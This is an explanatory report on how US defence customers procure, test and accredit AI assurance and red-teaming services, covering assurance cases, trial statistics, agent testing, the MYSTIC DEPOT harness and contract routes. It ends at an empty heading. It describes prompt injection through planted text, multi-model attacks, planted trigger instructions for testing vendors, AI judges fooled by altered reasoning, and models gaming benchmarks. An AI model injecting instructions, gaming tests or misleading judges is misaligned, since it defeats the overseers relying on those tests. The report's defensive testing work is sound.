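# Defence partnerships for AI safety and assurance: what procurement and security clearance require of AI security startups

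## What AI assurance firms offer defence customers, and who decides whether they may sell it

AI assurance means producing evidence and arguments that an AI system is safe, secure and fit for a stated use. Armed forces increasingly need it because they now use commercial AI models for planning, logistics and intelligence. A model that works well for an office worker may fail in a military headquarters, or fail only when an enemy triggers the failure. Defence ministries do some of the checking themselves and buy the rest, often from small, young companies.

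A company that wants to sell AI assurance to the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) must satisfy several officials from different offices. These officials have different requirements, and some never look at the company's tests.

### Assurance, safety and security

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve what its users intend, within a defined scope and over its whole life, without unacceptable risks. Staff of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) and two non-profit research bodies wrote the paper. As in military safety engineering, risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. An assurance case sets out the grounds for confidence as a structured argument, with evidence for each claim.

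The words "sufficient" and "unacceptable" imply that no AI system is free of risk, so somebody has to decide how much risk to tolerate. The word "scope" limits assurance to the use and version that were tested. A chatbot that passed its tests for summarising maintenance records has no assurance for choosing targets, and if the developer retrains it, the testers have to assess it again.

Johnson (2025), the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, said more plainly in a conference keynote that AI systems should do what they are supposed to do, not do what they are not supposed to do, and have the trust of the people who fight with them. The last requirement fits poorly with the others because trust is a fact about the soldiers, and a slick demonstration can produce it as readily as a careful test.

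Security means resisting an attacker. For example, an enemy could make a camera-steered robot vehicle swerve into a ditch with a printed adversarial patch, a pattern that means nothing to a person but makes an image-recognition model misread the scene.

Safety means that an AI system doesn't fail or misbehave even when no one is attacking it. For example, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) cites research in which AI models acting as military decision-makers leaned towards rapid escalation and pre-emptive strikes when time was short.

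The Pentagon has traditionally reviewed safety and security separately, and Kapusta and colleagues think this leaves gaps. Penetration testers look for familiar software flaws and may never try a doctored image. A safety board may confirm that the robot's mechanical parts are reliable without checking what a doctored image would make them do. Both may therefore approve a robot that a doctored image can still fool. The reviewers also lack a common vocabulary, since cyber specialists talk of threats and exploits while safety engineers talk of hazards and mishaps. The developer also repeats similar tests to satisfy each office.

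Protective tools can themselves be a weak point. The US Army wants AI agents (models that take actions through other software) to defend its networks, but an official quoted in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (Harper, 2026) said that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed." The same worry applies to any assurance product that runs on a military network, which is why the company selling it faces scrutiny as well as the AI system it assesses.

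### Who sells assurance

Some firms sell software that protects AI models. HiddenLayer, a company in Austin, Texas, told US standards officials that its main product monitors a model's inputs and outputs and responds to attacks, for instance by raising an alert. It offers defence customers an air-gapped version, which runs without a connection to the internet or the vendor, so their data stay with them. HiddenLayer (2025) promoted this version when it announced its place on a Missile Defense Agency contract. EnvZone's *Missile Defense Agency Awards 340 More SHIELD Contracts in $151B IDIQ Program* (2026) counts 2,440 such places.

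A smaller entrant, described in MIT CSAIL's *Refractal*, sells what it calls a control layer for agents in government and defence. The software records which tools an agent uses, what data it reads and what side effects it causes, and enforces the customer's policies while the agent runs. All of these descriptions come from sellers, and they explain what the software is for but don't include how often it catches an attack.

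Other firms sell testing. *Test and Evaluation Services*, a flyer from the Pentagon's CDAO, describes an agreement under which government bodies can order tests from vetted vendors. Buyers can order test data, analysis of a model's outputs, or a test harness, which is software that runs many AI systems through the same tests and records the scores. They can also have vendors test an algorithm alone, the whole system around it, the system in operational use, or how people work with it. Tradewinds' *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement (BPA)* also lists developing new tools and installing them in the customer's own environment.

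Scale AI, a San Francisco company, is the best-known example. In 2024 it won a one-year CDAO contract to build tests for language models. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that these would include test sets for military support work, such as organising findings from after-action reports. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) names IBM, Two Six, Kitware and ARiA as makers of test tools, with a disclaimer that naming a company does not imply endorsement.

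Demand has since moved towards continuous testing. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies asked industry for a harness that could test any vendor's AI. The project is called MYSTIC DEPOT (DefenseScoop, 2026). According to the request, as quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026), the tests must show not only how a model scores on its own but also whether people working with AI get better results than either people or AI alone. This comparison is much harder to make than scoring a model, because it requires human subjects and realistic tasks. A model that scores well can still fail in use if people trust it when it is wrong.

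Non-profit evaluators do a lot of work that a startup might hope to sell. MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government, built a process for testing AI called SEPTAR (Pomales, 2023). It did so for the Pentagon's developmental test office, which deals with tests during a system's design. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory does similar research. People from both organisations helped write the assurance framework above, so the non-profits help shape the standards that commercial firms may later have to meet.

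Frontier AI developers, which build the most capable general models, both supply AI to the military and have their models tested. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put AI on classified networks. Staff can also use Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok for unclassified work on a portal called GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Anthropic's Claude is absent from the portal after a dispute over limits on its military use.

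These developers know their models better than any outside tester does, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result. A Senate bill of October 2026 would still rely on them for most of the evidence. Vincent reports that it would require companies with Pentagon AI deals of $100 million or more to disclose thefts of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) within 72 hours of discovery, and worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding it material. The companies would also have to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

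Defence customers can have their own preferences about how often a model refuses requests. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reports obtaining contract papers in which the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that it had rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed the document as the signed version, then told Biddle to disregard the confirmation. Whatever the final text, the Pentagon had sought few refusals, and a safety tester would normally want to know which requests a model refuses.

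### The offices and the levels of secrecy

A startup that sells to the Pentagon deals with several bodies:

- Programme offices run particular weapons or software systems, state what those systems need and pay for it.
- CDAO, renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, supplies AI tools and AI testing across the department.
- DIU, with headquarters in Silicon Valley, looks for commercial products and pays for prototypes.
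- The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) decides whether a company may have access to classified information.
- An authorising official, of whom there are many, accepts by signature the risk of running a given system on a given network.

CDAO and DIU now both come under the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, according to the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*. DCSA is in a separate chain of command, for intelligence and security, so an official who supports a firm in one chain cannot give orders in the other.

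CDAO's change of name altered no contracts. The official announcement, in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), promised that existing programmes and solicitations would continue, and tasked the office with getting AI tools to the armed forces "at speed and scale". In 2024 CDAO had described its assurance staff's mission as providing "justified confidence" that AI systems meet requirements. An office can pursue both aims, but they will be in tension whenever a test result is late or bad. Outsiders may also struggle to find the right contact, as Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found only two officials on the renamed office's leadership page.

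What a firm may handle depends on how sensitive the information is. Public information is the least sensitive, followed by controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not classified but which rules require its holders to protect. The classified levels are above CUI. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, defines them by the harm a leak could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret.

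Under the same order, officials may also classify the vulnerabilities of systems relating to national security. This matters a great deal for firms that do red teaming, which means attacking a system, with permission, to find its failures, because these firms sell their findings about vulnerabilities. Such a firm might test a commercial model that anyone can use and produce a report that its own staff are not permitted to read.

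The Pentagon grades cloud services by impact level. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information (CUI), and level 6 covers Secret data. The three models on GenAI.mil have reached level 5, so staff may enter CUI into them but not Secret data.

### Five separate decisions

The example firm is a hypothetical 25-person company that sells red-teaming software for language models. The software sends a model large numbers of hostile prompts and records which ones make it leak data or ignore its instructions. One co-founder is not a US citizen, and a European investor holds 12% of the shares. An Army programme office wants to use the software on a Secret network, with the firm's engineers there to help. This raises five questions.

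| Question | Who answers it | What a yes leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the firm's evidence good? | The programme office and its testers | Whether anyone will pay |
| Is there a contract? | A contracting officer, who has legal power to commit the government | Whether the firm can protect what the customer sends it |
| Is the firm's own network secure enough for CUI? | The firm itself, an outside assessor or a government team, depending on the work | Whether the firm may see anything classified |
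| May the firm have access to classified information? | DCSA, once a sponsor (a government body or a cleared contractor) has stated a need | Whether its software may run on a classified network |
| May the product run on this network? | The authorising official for the network | Whether the tests find the flaws that matter |

The questions don't have to come up in this order, and several can be in progress at once, but answering one does not answer another. The co-founder's citizenship and the European stake will matter to DCSA, but they don't show whether the hostile prompts find real weaknesses. A rival with American founders and no foreign money would have an easier time with DCSA, even if its software were mediocre.

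Officials have kept firmly to these boundaries in DIU's plan to help startups get clearances. Under a programme launched in August 2026, DIU will sponsor selected firms for a facility clearance, the government's finding that a company may have access to classified information, before they have won a major contract. Sarah Pearson, who runs the programme, says that a firm that meets DIU's criteria will get the clearance if DCSA approves, because "they're the authority" (Vincent, 2026, *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*). DIU can start the process and hold the clearance afterwards, but it cannot grant one. The programme also treats slow security and cyber accreditation, and the complications of testing, as barriers that need their own contracts and approaches.

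Permission to run on a network is just as narrow. ChatGPT's level 5 status on GenAI.mil covers how the data that staff type into it is protected. It is not evidence of the quality of the model's advice, and a model with that status could still recommend a first strike in a war game.

Of the five questions, the one about evidence has the least settled decision-maker. DCSA decides on facility clearances and an authorising official signs off for each network, but the process that Kapusta and colleagues propose assigns no roles and sets no pass mark. It leaves a system's developers to agree with the people concerned how much confidence is enough. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers testers guidance, but applying it takes people with time and skill, and the Pentagon is short of staff for at least one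 related task. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal bodies for Congress, that the office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

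## How defence customers judge the evidence an AI assurance firm produces

A defence customer uses an assurance firm's test results to decide whether an AI system is good enough to use. Suppose the hypothetical 25-person red-teaming company sends 299 hostile prompts to a language model that the Army wants to run, and the model resists every one. Before relying on this result, the Army programme office needs to know what it proves and why it should still hold in a headquarters that a real enemy is attacking.

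### The assurance case and who accepts it

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides an assurance case into claims, evidence and an argument. A claim is a statement that must be true for the system to be acceptable. Evidence is what testers have observed. The argument is the reasoning for why observations made under test conditions support a claim about the system in service.

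The company might claim that the model will not reveal CUI to a user who lacks permission to see it. Its evidence is the 299 prompts. In its argument, the company would have to show that the prompts resemble what real users and attackers will send, that the Army will run the same version with the same databases attached, and that the scoring software detects a leak when one occurs. A vendor's report can easily leave out this argument. Richard and colleagues worry most about this omission, because a clear claim and many results look like assurance even if nobody has examined whether the results support the claim.

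The framework that Kapusta and colleagues proposed for the Pentagon turns its definition of assurance into one top-level claim about the system. Developers break this into smaller claims and decide what evidence each one needs and how reviewers will decide whether to accept it. They then test, fix and retest until stakeholders accept the top-level claim. Deciding on the evidence before testing matters because a firm that sees its results first can pick a claim to fit them.

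Under this framework, a system is assured only once those stakeholders have enough confidence and have accepted the case, so a firm cannot declare it assured. Richard and colleagues also separate the tester's work from the decision to field a system. Testers produce data, evaluators judge it against stated criteria, and an authority, usually outside the test organisation, weighs that judgement against operational need, cost and schedule. This authority can reasonably field a system with mediocre results if the alternative is worse, or reject one with excellent results because it costs too much.

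The Pentagon has no common standard for these decisions yet. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the annual defence policy law, Congress told a team under the head of CDAO to write a standard assessment framework by June 2027. The Pentagon must then use it to assess all its major AI systems by January 2028. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures and a way to reuse assessments by other government bodies, which could spare a firm from repeating its tests for each customer.

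*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) points out that Congress set no performance thresholds itself and that developers release new frontier models many times a year, far faster than this timetable. It also objects to the definition of a major system, which requires at least 500 users a year, because a powerful model that a few dozen planners use for very consequential work could fall outside it.

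### What testers have to document

CDAO (2024) published four testing frameworks in May 2024, covering the AI model alone, its integration into a larger system, the people who work with it, and its operational use. CDAO also prompts teams to ask whether they use test results to improve their models, whether they have clear indicators for retiring a capability, and how they document and communicate results so that the organisation stays accountable. It directs teams to the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a programme whose products help testers reproduce and trace their results.

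Kapusta and colleagues list the paperwork in more detail. They want a description of the system, its mission, its users and its foreseeable misuse, along with its algorithms, its data and the reasons for its design. The assurance plan then names the types of evidence, the methods of validation and the procedure for handling later changes. For a red-teaming firm, this would mean recording at least:

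- the exact model version, its standing instructions, and the tools and data attached to it
- where the hostile prompts came from, and how many attempts the testers made with each
- how the firm scored the answers, and how often a person checked the scores
- each failure, the attempted fix and the result of the retest
- the changes to the system that would make the results out of date.

Larger programmes face further rules. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook for developmental testers has a section on the CDAO frameworks. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets policy and procedures for operational testing, or testing under realistic conditions of use, of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation issued the manual, and the Pentagon has since cut that office. Good records let a second team repeat a test and find its mistakes, but a firm can also keep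 good records of a weak test.

### What 299 clean trials prove

The figure of 299 comes from a short calculation. Suppose that the company claims the model fails in under 1% of cases. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the model would pass any one trial with probability 0.99 and would pass *n* independent trials in a row with probability 0.99^*n*. The tester wants enough trials to make a clean run unlikely if the claim is false, and the usual standard for "unlikely" is below 5%:

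0.99^*n* < 0.05, so *n* > ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

At least 299 trials without a failure are needed to support the claim that a model's failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, since 0.99^299 is about 0.0495. The confidence level means that a model with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass the test less than one time in twenty, not that the claim has a 95% probability of being true. A customer who tested twenty models that each failed 1% of the time should expect about one to pass.

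Small changes in the claim or the test alter the number a lot:

| Claim at 95% confidence | Result | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in under 5% of cases | No failures | 59 |
| Fails in under 1% of cases | No failures | 299 |
| Fails in under 1% of cases | No failures, but the scoring misses one failure in five | 373 |
| Fails in under 1% of cases | One failure | 473 |
| Fails in under 0.1% of cases | No failures | 2,995 |

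The tester has to fix the number of trials in advance. If a firm plans 299 trials, sees a failure and then extends the test to 473, hoping for no more failures, it has given itself two chances to pass, so its real confidence is below 95%. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued guidance on the statistical validity of AI benchmark results.

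Even with a fixed number of trials, the inference fails against an attacker who adapts. The 1% is an average over the prompts the tester chose, and an enemy will look for the ones that work. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 299 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, by the same arithmetic that made 299 clean trials convincing. Real attackers do better because they learn from each refusal, and they can reuse any prompt that works. For a security claim, the number of attempts a skilled attacker needed and the access they had to the model are more useful than the average failure rate.

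A less obvious problem is that correlated prompts provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Suppose the company writes 30 different attacks and uses software to reword each one ten times, giving 300 prompts. If the model always treats rewordings of the same attack alike, the test contains only 30 independent trials, and a run with no failures rules out failure rates above about 9.5%. If the results for those rewordings have a correlation of only 0.5, the standard correction for clustered samples divides 300 by 1 + 9 × 0.5, which gives the equivalent of about 55 trials and a bound of roughly 5%. Red-teaming software can produce rewordings very easily, so a customer should ask how many distinct attacks a large total contains.

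A model update also invalidates the inference, because the 299 trials were run on the old version. If the developer updates the model every month, the tester needs 3,588 trials a year to keep making the same claim. Software can run that many prompts against a chatbot in an afternoon, but it can't do so when each trial needs a team of officers and a realistic exercise.

### Why agents make the argument harder

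This calculation treats a trial as one prompt and one answer. But an AI agent works through a series of steps, reading sources, using tools and sometimes handing tasks to other agents. The Pentagon launched such a system, Agent Network, in June 2026. Its agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders, and the department has promised to test the system rigorously.

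Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices to see whether existing methods could support a promise like this. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices and concluded that agents weaken all of them.

Testers usually assume that they can sort a system's behaviour into groups and test a sample from each. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that reassigns units during a battle. It proposes to move a maintenance unit between support areas and, an hour before the main attack, to move the unit screening that attack. A tester who groups both as "unit reassignments" might test only the harmless one.

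Agents also choose much of what they read. If an agent consults different sources when the tester changes the scenario, the tester cannot easily tell whether the scenario or the sources changed the outcome. An enemy can plant text in those sources that the agent mistakes for an instruction. Checking the format of incoming data will not catch this attack, which is known as prompt injection.

An agent's memory undermines test results more slowly. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a picture of ships at sea from one watch to the next. That picture includes the agent's own earlier guesses, which the officer taking over cannot tell from observations. The software version stays the same throughout, so the usual rules on software changes never trigger a retest. A tester could make the trials independent by wiping the memory before each one, but would then not be testing the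 agent as the military uses it, with months of memory.

Long chains of steps also raise the failure rate. If an agent fails on 1% of its actions and a mission takes 20 independent actions, the chance of at least one failure is about 18%. In practice, each action affects the next, so two staffs who give a planning agent identical inputs can receive different plans even though neither has made a mistake.

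Some failures appear only when several models work together. In a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, which Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for either model alone. The attacker chose the pair deliberately, so the figure does not predict how often a military system would fail, but it does show that a combination of models can be unsafe even when each model tests as safe alone.

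Human oversight may not make up for these gaps. Officers approve more of an agent's recommendations when the agent improves, but also when they stop checking its work, so a high approval rate is poor evidence of either. Richard and colleagues suggest recording when officers reject a recommendation and why.

Most of their case rests on reasoning about how agents work. They ran no experiments and relied on public documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. The points about memory and self-chosen sources are still hard to dispute because they follow directly from how agents operate. How often the resulting errors would matter in a real headquarters is unknown.

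Their remedy is to replace a broad claim, such as "this agent is safe for command and control", with ten narrower claims that a tester can support. One limits the agent to a stated role and context. Another is that testers can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks acceptable, which requires them to examine every step. A third is that software checks the most consequential actions against written rules before the agent carries them out so that, for example, the agent can't reassign a unit without the required authorisation.

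Other claims are about how an agent changes over time. Testers would run the agent repeatedly on the same task, with the same version, tools and starting memory, to learn how much its behaviour normally varies. Monitors could then flag anything outside that range. The military could also keep a frozen copy of the agent as certified and feed both versions a sample of live inputs, to see how far the working agent has drifted. Where no test can supply the evidence, Richard and colleagues want someone to take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty and to set conditions under which the approval expires.

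This would make the decision to field an agent a continuing one and change what an assurance firm sells. A firm could earn steady income from monitoring and retesting instead of selling a single report, but it would also have a financial interest in recommending more tests. The methods need more work. Richard and colleagues borrow the idea of a stated role from self-driving cars, whose developers list the weather, roads and speeds that a car can handle. Battlefields are much harder to describe in advance, and the enemy is trying to change them.

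### MYSTIC DEPOT and the Defense Intelligence Agency's request

Programme offices cannot do this much testing by hand every time a developer releases a model. In March 2026, DIU and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence invited bids for MYSTIC DEPOT, a harness project intended to automate much of this testing. The project also covers government benchmarks, and both bodies intend to use the harness in many programmes.

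DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* lists the harness's main components: an interface to the model under test, an execution engine that runs the tests, components that score the answers and report the results, and a monitoring component that takes in new models and evaluates them automatically. The harness has to work on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on air-gapped systems.

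The harness must also recreate poor network conditions in a way that testers can repeat. Military units often have weak or broken connections, and a model that depends on a remote database may behave very differently when it can't reach it. DIU also wants the harness to automate red teaming by running hostile prompts and known attack patterns. The example company's software does much the same, so it could become a component of the harness or lose business to it.

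The benchmarks may be the harder half of the job. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*, vendors must provide a method for working out which capabilities a mission needs, breaking them into measurable tasks and writing realistic scenarios with clear scoring rules. They must set baselines with open models and show that a benchmark is valid and reliable and separates better performance from worse. The method must cover unclassified, Secret and Top Secret work, and vendors must supply training materials.

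DIU also wants benchmarks that resist gaming. AIRC (2025), a university-led research centre that works for the Pentagon, warned that public test data will probably end up in the training data of language models. A model can then score well on questions it has already seen. AIRC recommended private data sets for each task, which the government would use only for testing. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST took a similar approach in July 2026, with a platform that grades models on exclusive data. However, outsiders can't check whether the questions in a private test are any good, and a developer who receives scores repeatedly can tune a model to the test without seeing a question.

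The most demanding requirement is to compare people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. If officers succeed in 70% of exercises unaided and 80% with an AI tool, a tester needs about 290 exercises in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing the AI alone adds a third, cheaper group. Few assurance startups could recruit enough officers for this, and a harness cannot replace them. Customers will probably settle for smaller studies that detect only large benefits or harms.

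DIU insisted that the harness give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors", as Peck reported in Military Times. Bids were due on 24 March 2026, and DIU does not appear to have announced an award by early December.

In *Artificial Intelligence Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEVV) Capability Request for Information*, the Defense Intelligence Agency (2026) made a less definite request at about the same time. It asked companies what methods and tools existed, whereas DIU described a product it wanted to buy. The agency published the notice in January, updated it on 4 February and set a deadline of 19 February. A request for information does not promise a contract.

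Much of what the agency wanted resembles MYSTIC DEPOT, including automated testing throughout a system's life and across networks at different levels of secrecy, but the agency put more emphasis on the people who read the results. It wanted measures that would help users and senior leaders, including those who must authorise a system's use, judge how far to trust it. It also wanted a common standard that could be adapted to particular missions, from analysis to targeting, and hoped to build on other agencies' work rather than duplicate it. The agency's request for these measures suggests that even a large intelligence service was still working out how to judge AI tests in early 2026.

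Both projects would give the government more control over testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* goes further and recommends standard safety thresholds during procurement, benchmarking after purchase and a shared repository of benchmarks, so that the Pentagon depends less on vendor-led or ad hoc evaluations.

### Telling a good red-teaming vendor from a bad one

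CDAO's testing purchase agreement alone has 79 vendors, so a programme office needs a way to choose among them. Results from past jobs are a poor guide, because a report with no failures may come from a safe model or an incompetent tester, and one with hundreds of failures may describe the same weakness in different wordings.

A better method is to plant weaknesses and see whether the vendor finds them. The customer could give a test model hidden instructions triggered by a certain phrase, or put a unique false record in its database, so that any appearance of the record proves a leak. The vendor would attack the model without knowing what was planted. The customer should also include a version with no planted weaknesses and check any flaws the vendor reports in it, since false alarms waste the developers' time.

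Such a trial has to be fairly large. Suppose one vendor finds 18 of 20 planted flaws and another finds 14. The first score is consistent with a true detection rate of about 68% to 99%, and the second with about 46% to 88%. Even if the first vendor found the same 14 flaws as the second plus four more, two equally good vendors would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, because people tend to plant weaknesses they already understand.

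A customer who hires two vendors can use the overlap in their findings to estimate how many flaws both missed. If one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15 and they have 5 in common, the customer can use a method ecologists use to count animals and estimate the total as 20 × 15 / 5, or 60. The vendors have found 30 different flaws between them, so about 30 would remain. This assumes the two searches were independent. If both vendors used the same public collection of attacks, they will have found the same easy flaws, and the true total is probably higher.

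Customers should also check how a vendor scores its results, since many tools now use a second AI model as the judge. Richard and colleagues cite several attempts to validate these judges. Zhuge and colleagues (2024) built judges that gather their own evidence before scoring, and reported that they were nearly as reliable as human reviewers on software tasks. Lù and colleagues (2025) compared judges with expert verdicts on agents' work and found none that performed well on every type of task. Khalifa and colleagues (2026) changed an agent's written reasoning but not its actions, which raised the judges' false positives (verdicts of success on failed tasks) by up to 90%.

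These results suggest that an AI judge can sort through many transcripts but should not give the final verdict, especially if an enemy could influence what it reads. Richard and colleagues reach the same conclusion. NIST considers AI tools for reviewing transcripts relatively new and expects evaluators to keep combining them with manual inspection. The agency found that reviewer models did best when people gave them concrete examples of what to look for and what to ignore. A buyer can therefore ask a vendor for its AI judge's error rate, measured against human reviewers on transcripts similar to the buyer's own.

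None of these studies ranks commercial red-teaming products. Richard and colleagues call red teaming of multi-agent systems immature and report no unified public protocol for it, even at the frontier AI companies. Without one, two vendors' success rates are hard to compare, because the vendors may have used different attacks, allowed different numbers of attempts or counted different things as a failure. The news reports on MYSTIC DEPOT don't mention a minimum detection rate for its automated red teaming either. To compare vendors, a programme office will have to set them all the same task and have its own staff read a sample of the transcripts.

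## The contracts through which defence customers buy AI assurance

A programme office that has picked a good red-teaming vendor still needs a legal way to pay it. Ordinary defence contracts can take years to win and may require special accounting systems that a 25-person company won't have, so startups usually enter the defence market by one of five other routes: small-business research awards, prototype agreements, prizes, lists of pre-approved vendors, or subcontracts under a larger firm. Press releases about these routes often include large sums, but some are ceilings that no customer has agreed to spend.

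### Small-business research awards

Congress created the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) in 1982. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026), federal agencies that spend $100 million or more a year on outside research must reserve 3.2% of it for SBIR. A smaller related programme, STTR, pays for joint work with universities and other research institutions.

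An applicant can have at most 500 employees, and US citizens or permanent residents must generally own more than half of it. A European investor owns 12% of the example firm, so the firm would qualify as long as its foreign co-founder is a permanent resident or owns less than 38%.

The firm submits a proposal on a published topic or offers its own idea under an "open topic". A Phase I award pays for a feasibility study, and a Phase II award pays for developing and demonstrating a prototype. Phase III is a commercial sale or a government purchase funded from outside the programme. An agency can make a Phase III purchase of any size without a new competition, because the firm has already won one. In September 2022, for example, the government placed a $65 million Phase III order for delivering software to air-gapped networks, based on a Phase I contract.

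Legal authority for both programmes lapsed for six months, until President Trump signed a renewal on 13 April 2026 that runs to 30 September 2031. A startup that was relying on a Phase II award could have run out of money during the lapse.

The new law tightens checks on foreign ties by requiring agencies to assess each applicant's security risk and reject firms with risky connections to companies on certain government lists, such as the list of Chinese military companies. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Brings New Opportunities and Obligations to Consider* (2026), expects reviewers to look at foreign ownership, employees' affiliations and cybersecurity practices too. The example firm's 12% European stake does not bar it, but the firm should expect questions about the stake long before it deals with DCSA. Phase II winners can also now spend part of an allowance of up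 to $50,000 per project on cybersecurity help, which many small firms need before they can hold defence data.

### Prototype agreements and prizes

An other transaction agreement is a type of contract, exempt from most procurement rules, that the Pentagon uses to buy prototypes quickly. DIU awards these agreements through a commercial solutions opening. It publishes a problem, such as the need for the MYSTIC DEPOT harness, and companies answer with a short brief or slide deck. DIU invites the most promising ones to pitch, asks one or more for a full proposal, and negotiates the price and terms. The Pentagon can then buy the product without another competition if the prototype succeeds and the prototype award was competitive.

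GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), a report by the congressional auditors, counts 450 DIU prototype awards between fiscal years 2016 and 2023. DIU told GAO that 51% of completed prototypes had moved to production. That figure leaves out unfinished prototypes and covers everything from software to underwater drones, so it doesn't mean the example firm has an even chance. It also doesn't show how much the Pentagon went on to buy. GAO found that DIU had not set performance goals or metrics for its current strategy.

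Prizes pay for a good demonstration and commit the customer to nothing further. The Army's xTech AI Grand Challenge, which ended in September 2025, sought tools that prepare and check data for AI. *Army selects six winners in xTech AI Grand Challenge competition* (Hepburn, 2025) lists final prizes from $500,000 for Ozni AI to $25,000 for R-DEX Systems. Exia Labs took fifth place and $50,000 with a verification and validation tool, which was the closest to assurance, judging by its title. Finalists had earlier received $35,000 each to develop their prototypes.

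The six final prizes totalled $1.1 million, from a $2 million pool. The winners also got places in a business accelerator, which offers mentoring and introductions to Army programmes. If each employee of the example firm costs $200,000 a year, its annual payroll is $5 million, and even the top prize would cover only about five weeks of it. The main reason to enter is therefore that Army engineers will see the product.

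### Why a place on a list is not revenue

The Pentagon's 2022 testing agreement is a blanket purchase agreement, which fixes terms in advance and lets customers place orders later. JAIC, the AI office that became part of CDAO, announced that 44 small and 35 large businesses had won places. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon’s AI center awards contracts to 79 companies* described each contract as worth up to $15 million, which would put the combined maximum at about $1.2 billion.

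The rules for buyers are much less generous. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement Ordering Guide* (2022) sets a total ceiling of $249.5 million and applies the $15 million limit to each order. If customers spent all of it, the average vendor would receive about $3.2 million over five years. Customers also have to fund their own orders and invite all 79 vendors to bid on any order above $3,500, so vendors on the list must still compete with each other for those orders.

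Customers seem to have made little or no use of the JAIC test and evaluation agreement. *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) Test And Evaluation (T&E)*, a page from the procurement data service HigherGov, shows no money committed through the agreement by about spring 2025, more than three years after it began. The page also lists no vendors, so its data may be incomplete, and customers may have placed orders since. But HigherGov's *Blanket Purchase Agreement W52P1J22A0073*, a separate record for Scale AI's place on the agreement, also shows no money committed as of April 2025. If this record is right, Scale AI's 2024 contract to test language models was awarded outside the agreement.

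The Pentagon was buying similar work through other contracts. Intelligence Community News' *Greystones secures CDAO AI Talent 2.0 contract* reports that CDAO got support for its testing division through a list for hiring AI staff. One company on a sister list, for data preparation, had $12.7 million in orders, according to HigherGov. The lack of orders under the testing agreement therefore doesn't prove a lack of demand for testing. Officials may have found other contracts easier to use, or bought testing as part of a larger job.

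The agreement takes orders until January 2027, but CDAO admitted no new vendors in fiscal 2025. Tradewinds, the office's buying portal, directs newcomers to its Solutions Marketplace instead. A company submits a short video pitch there, and if reviewers rate it "awardable", Pentagon buyers can negotiate a contract without holding another competition. This helps when a buyer already wants the product, but the company still has to find that buyer.

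### HiddenLayer's contracts

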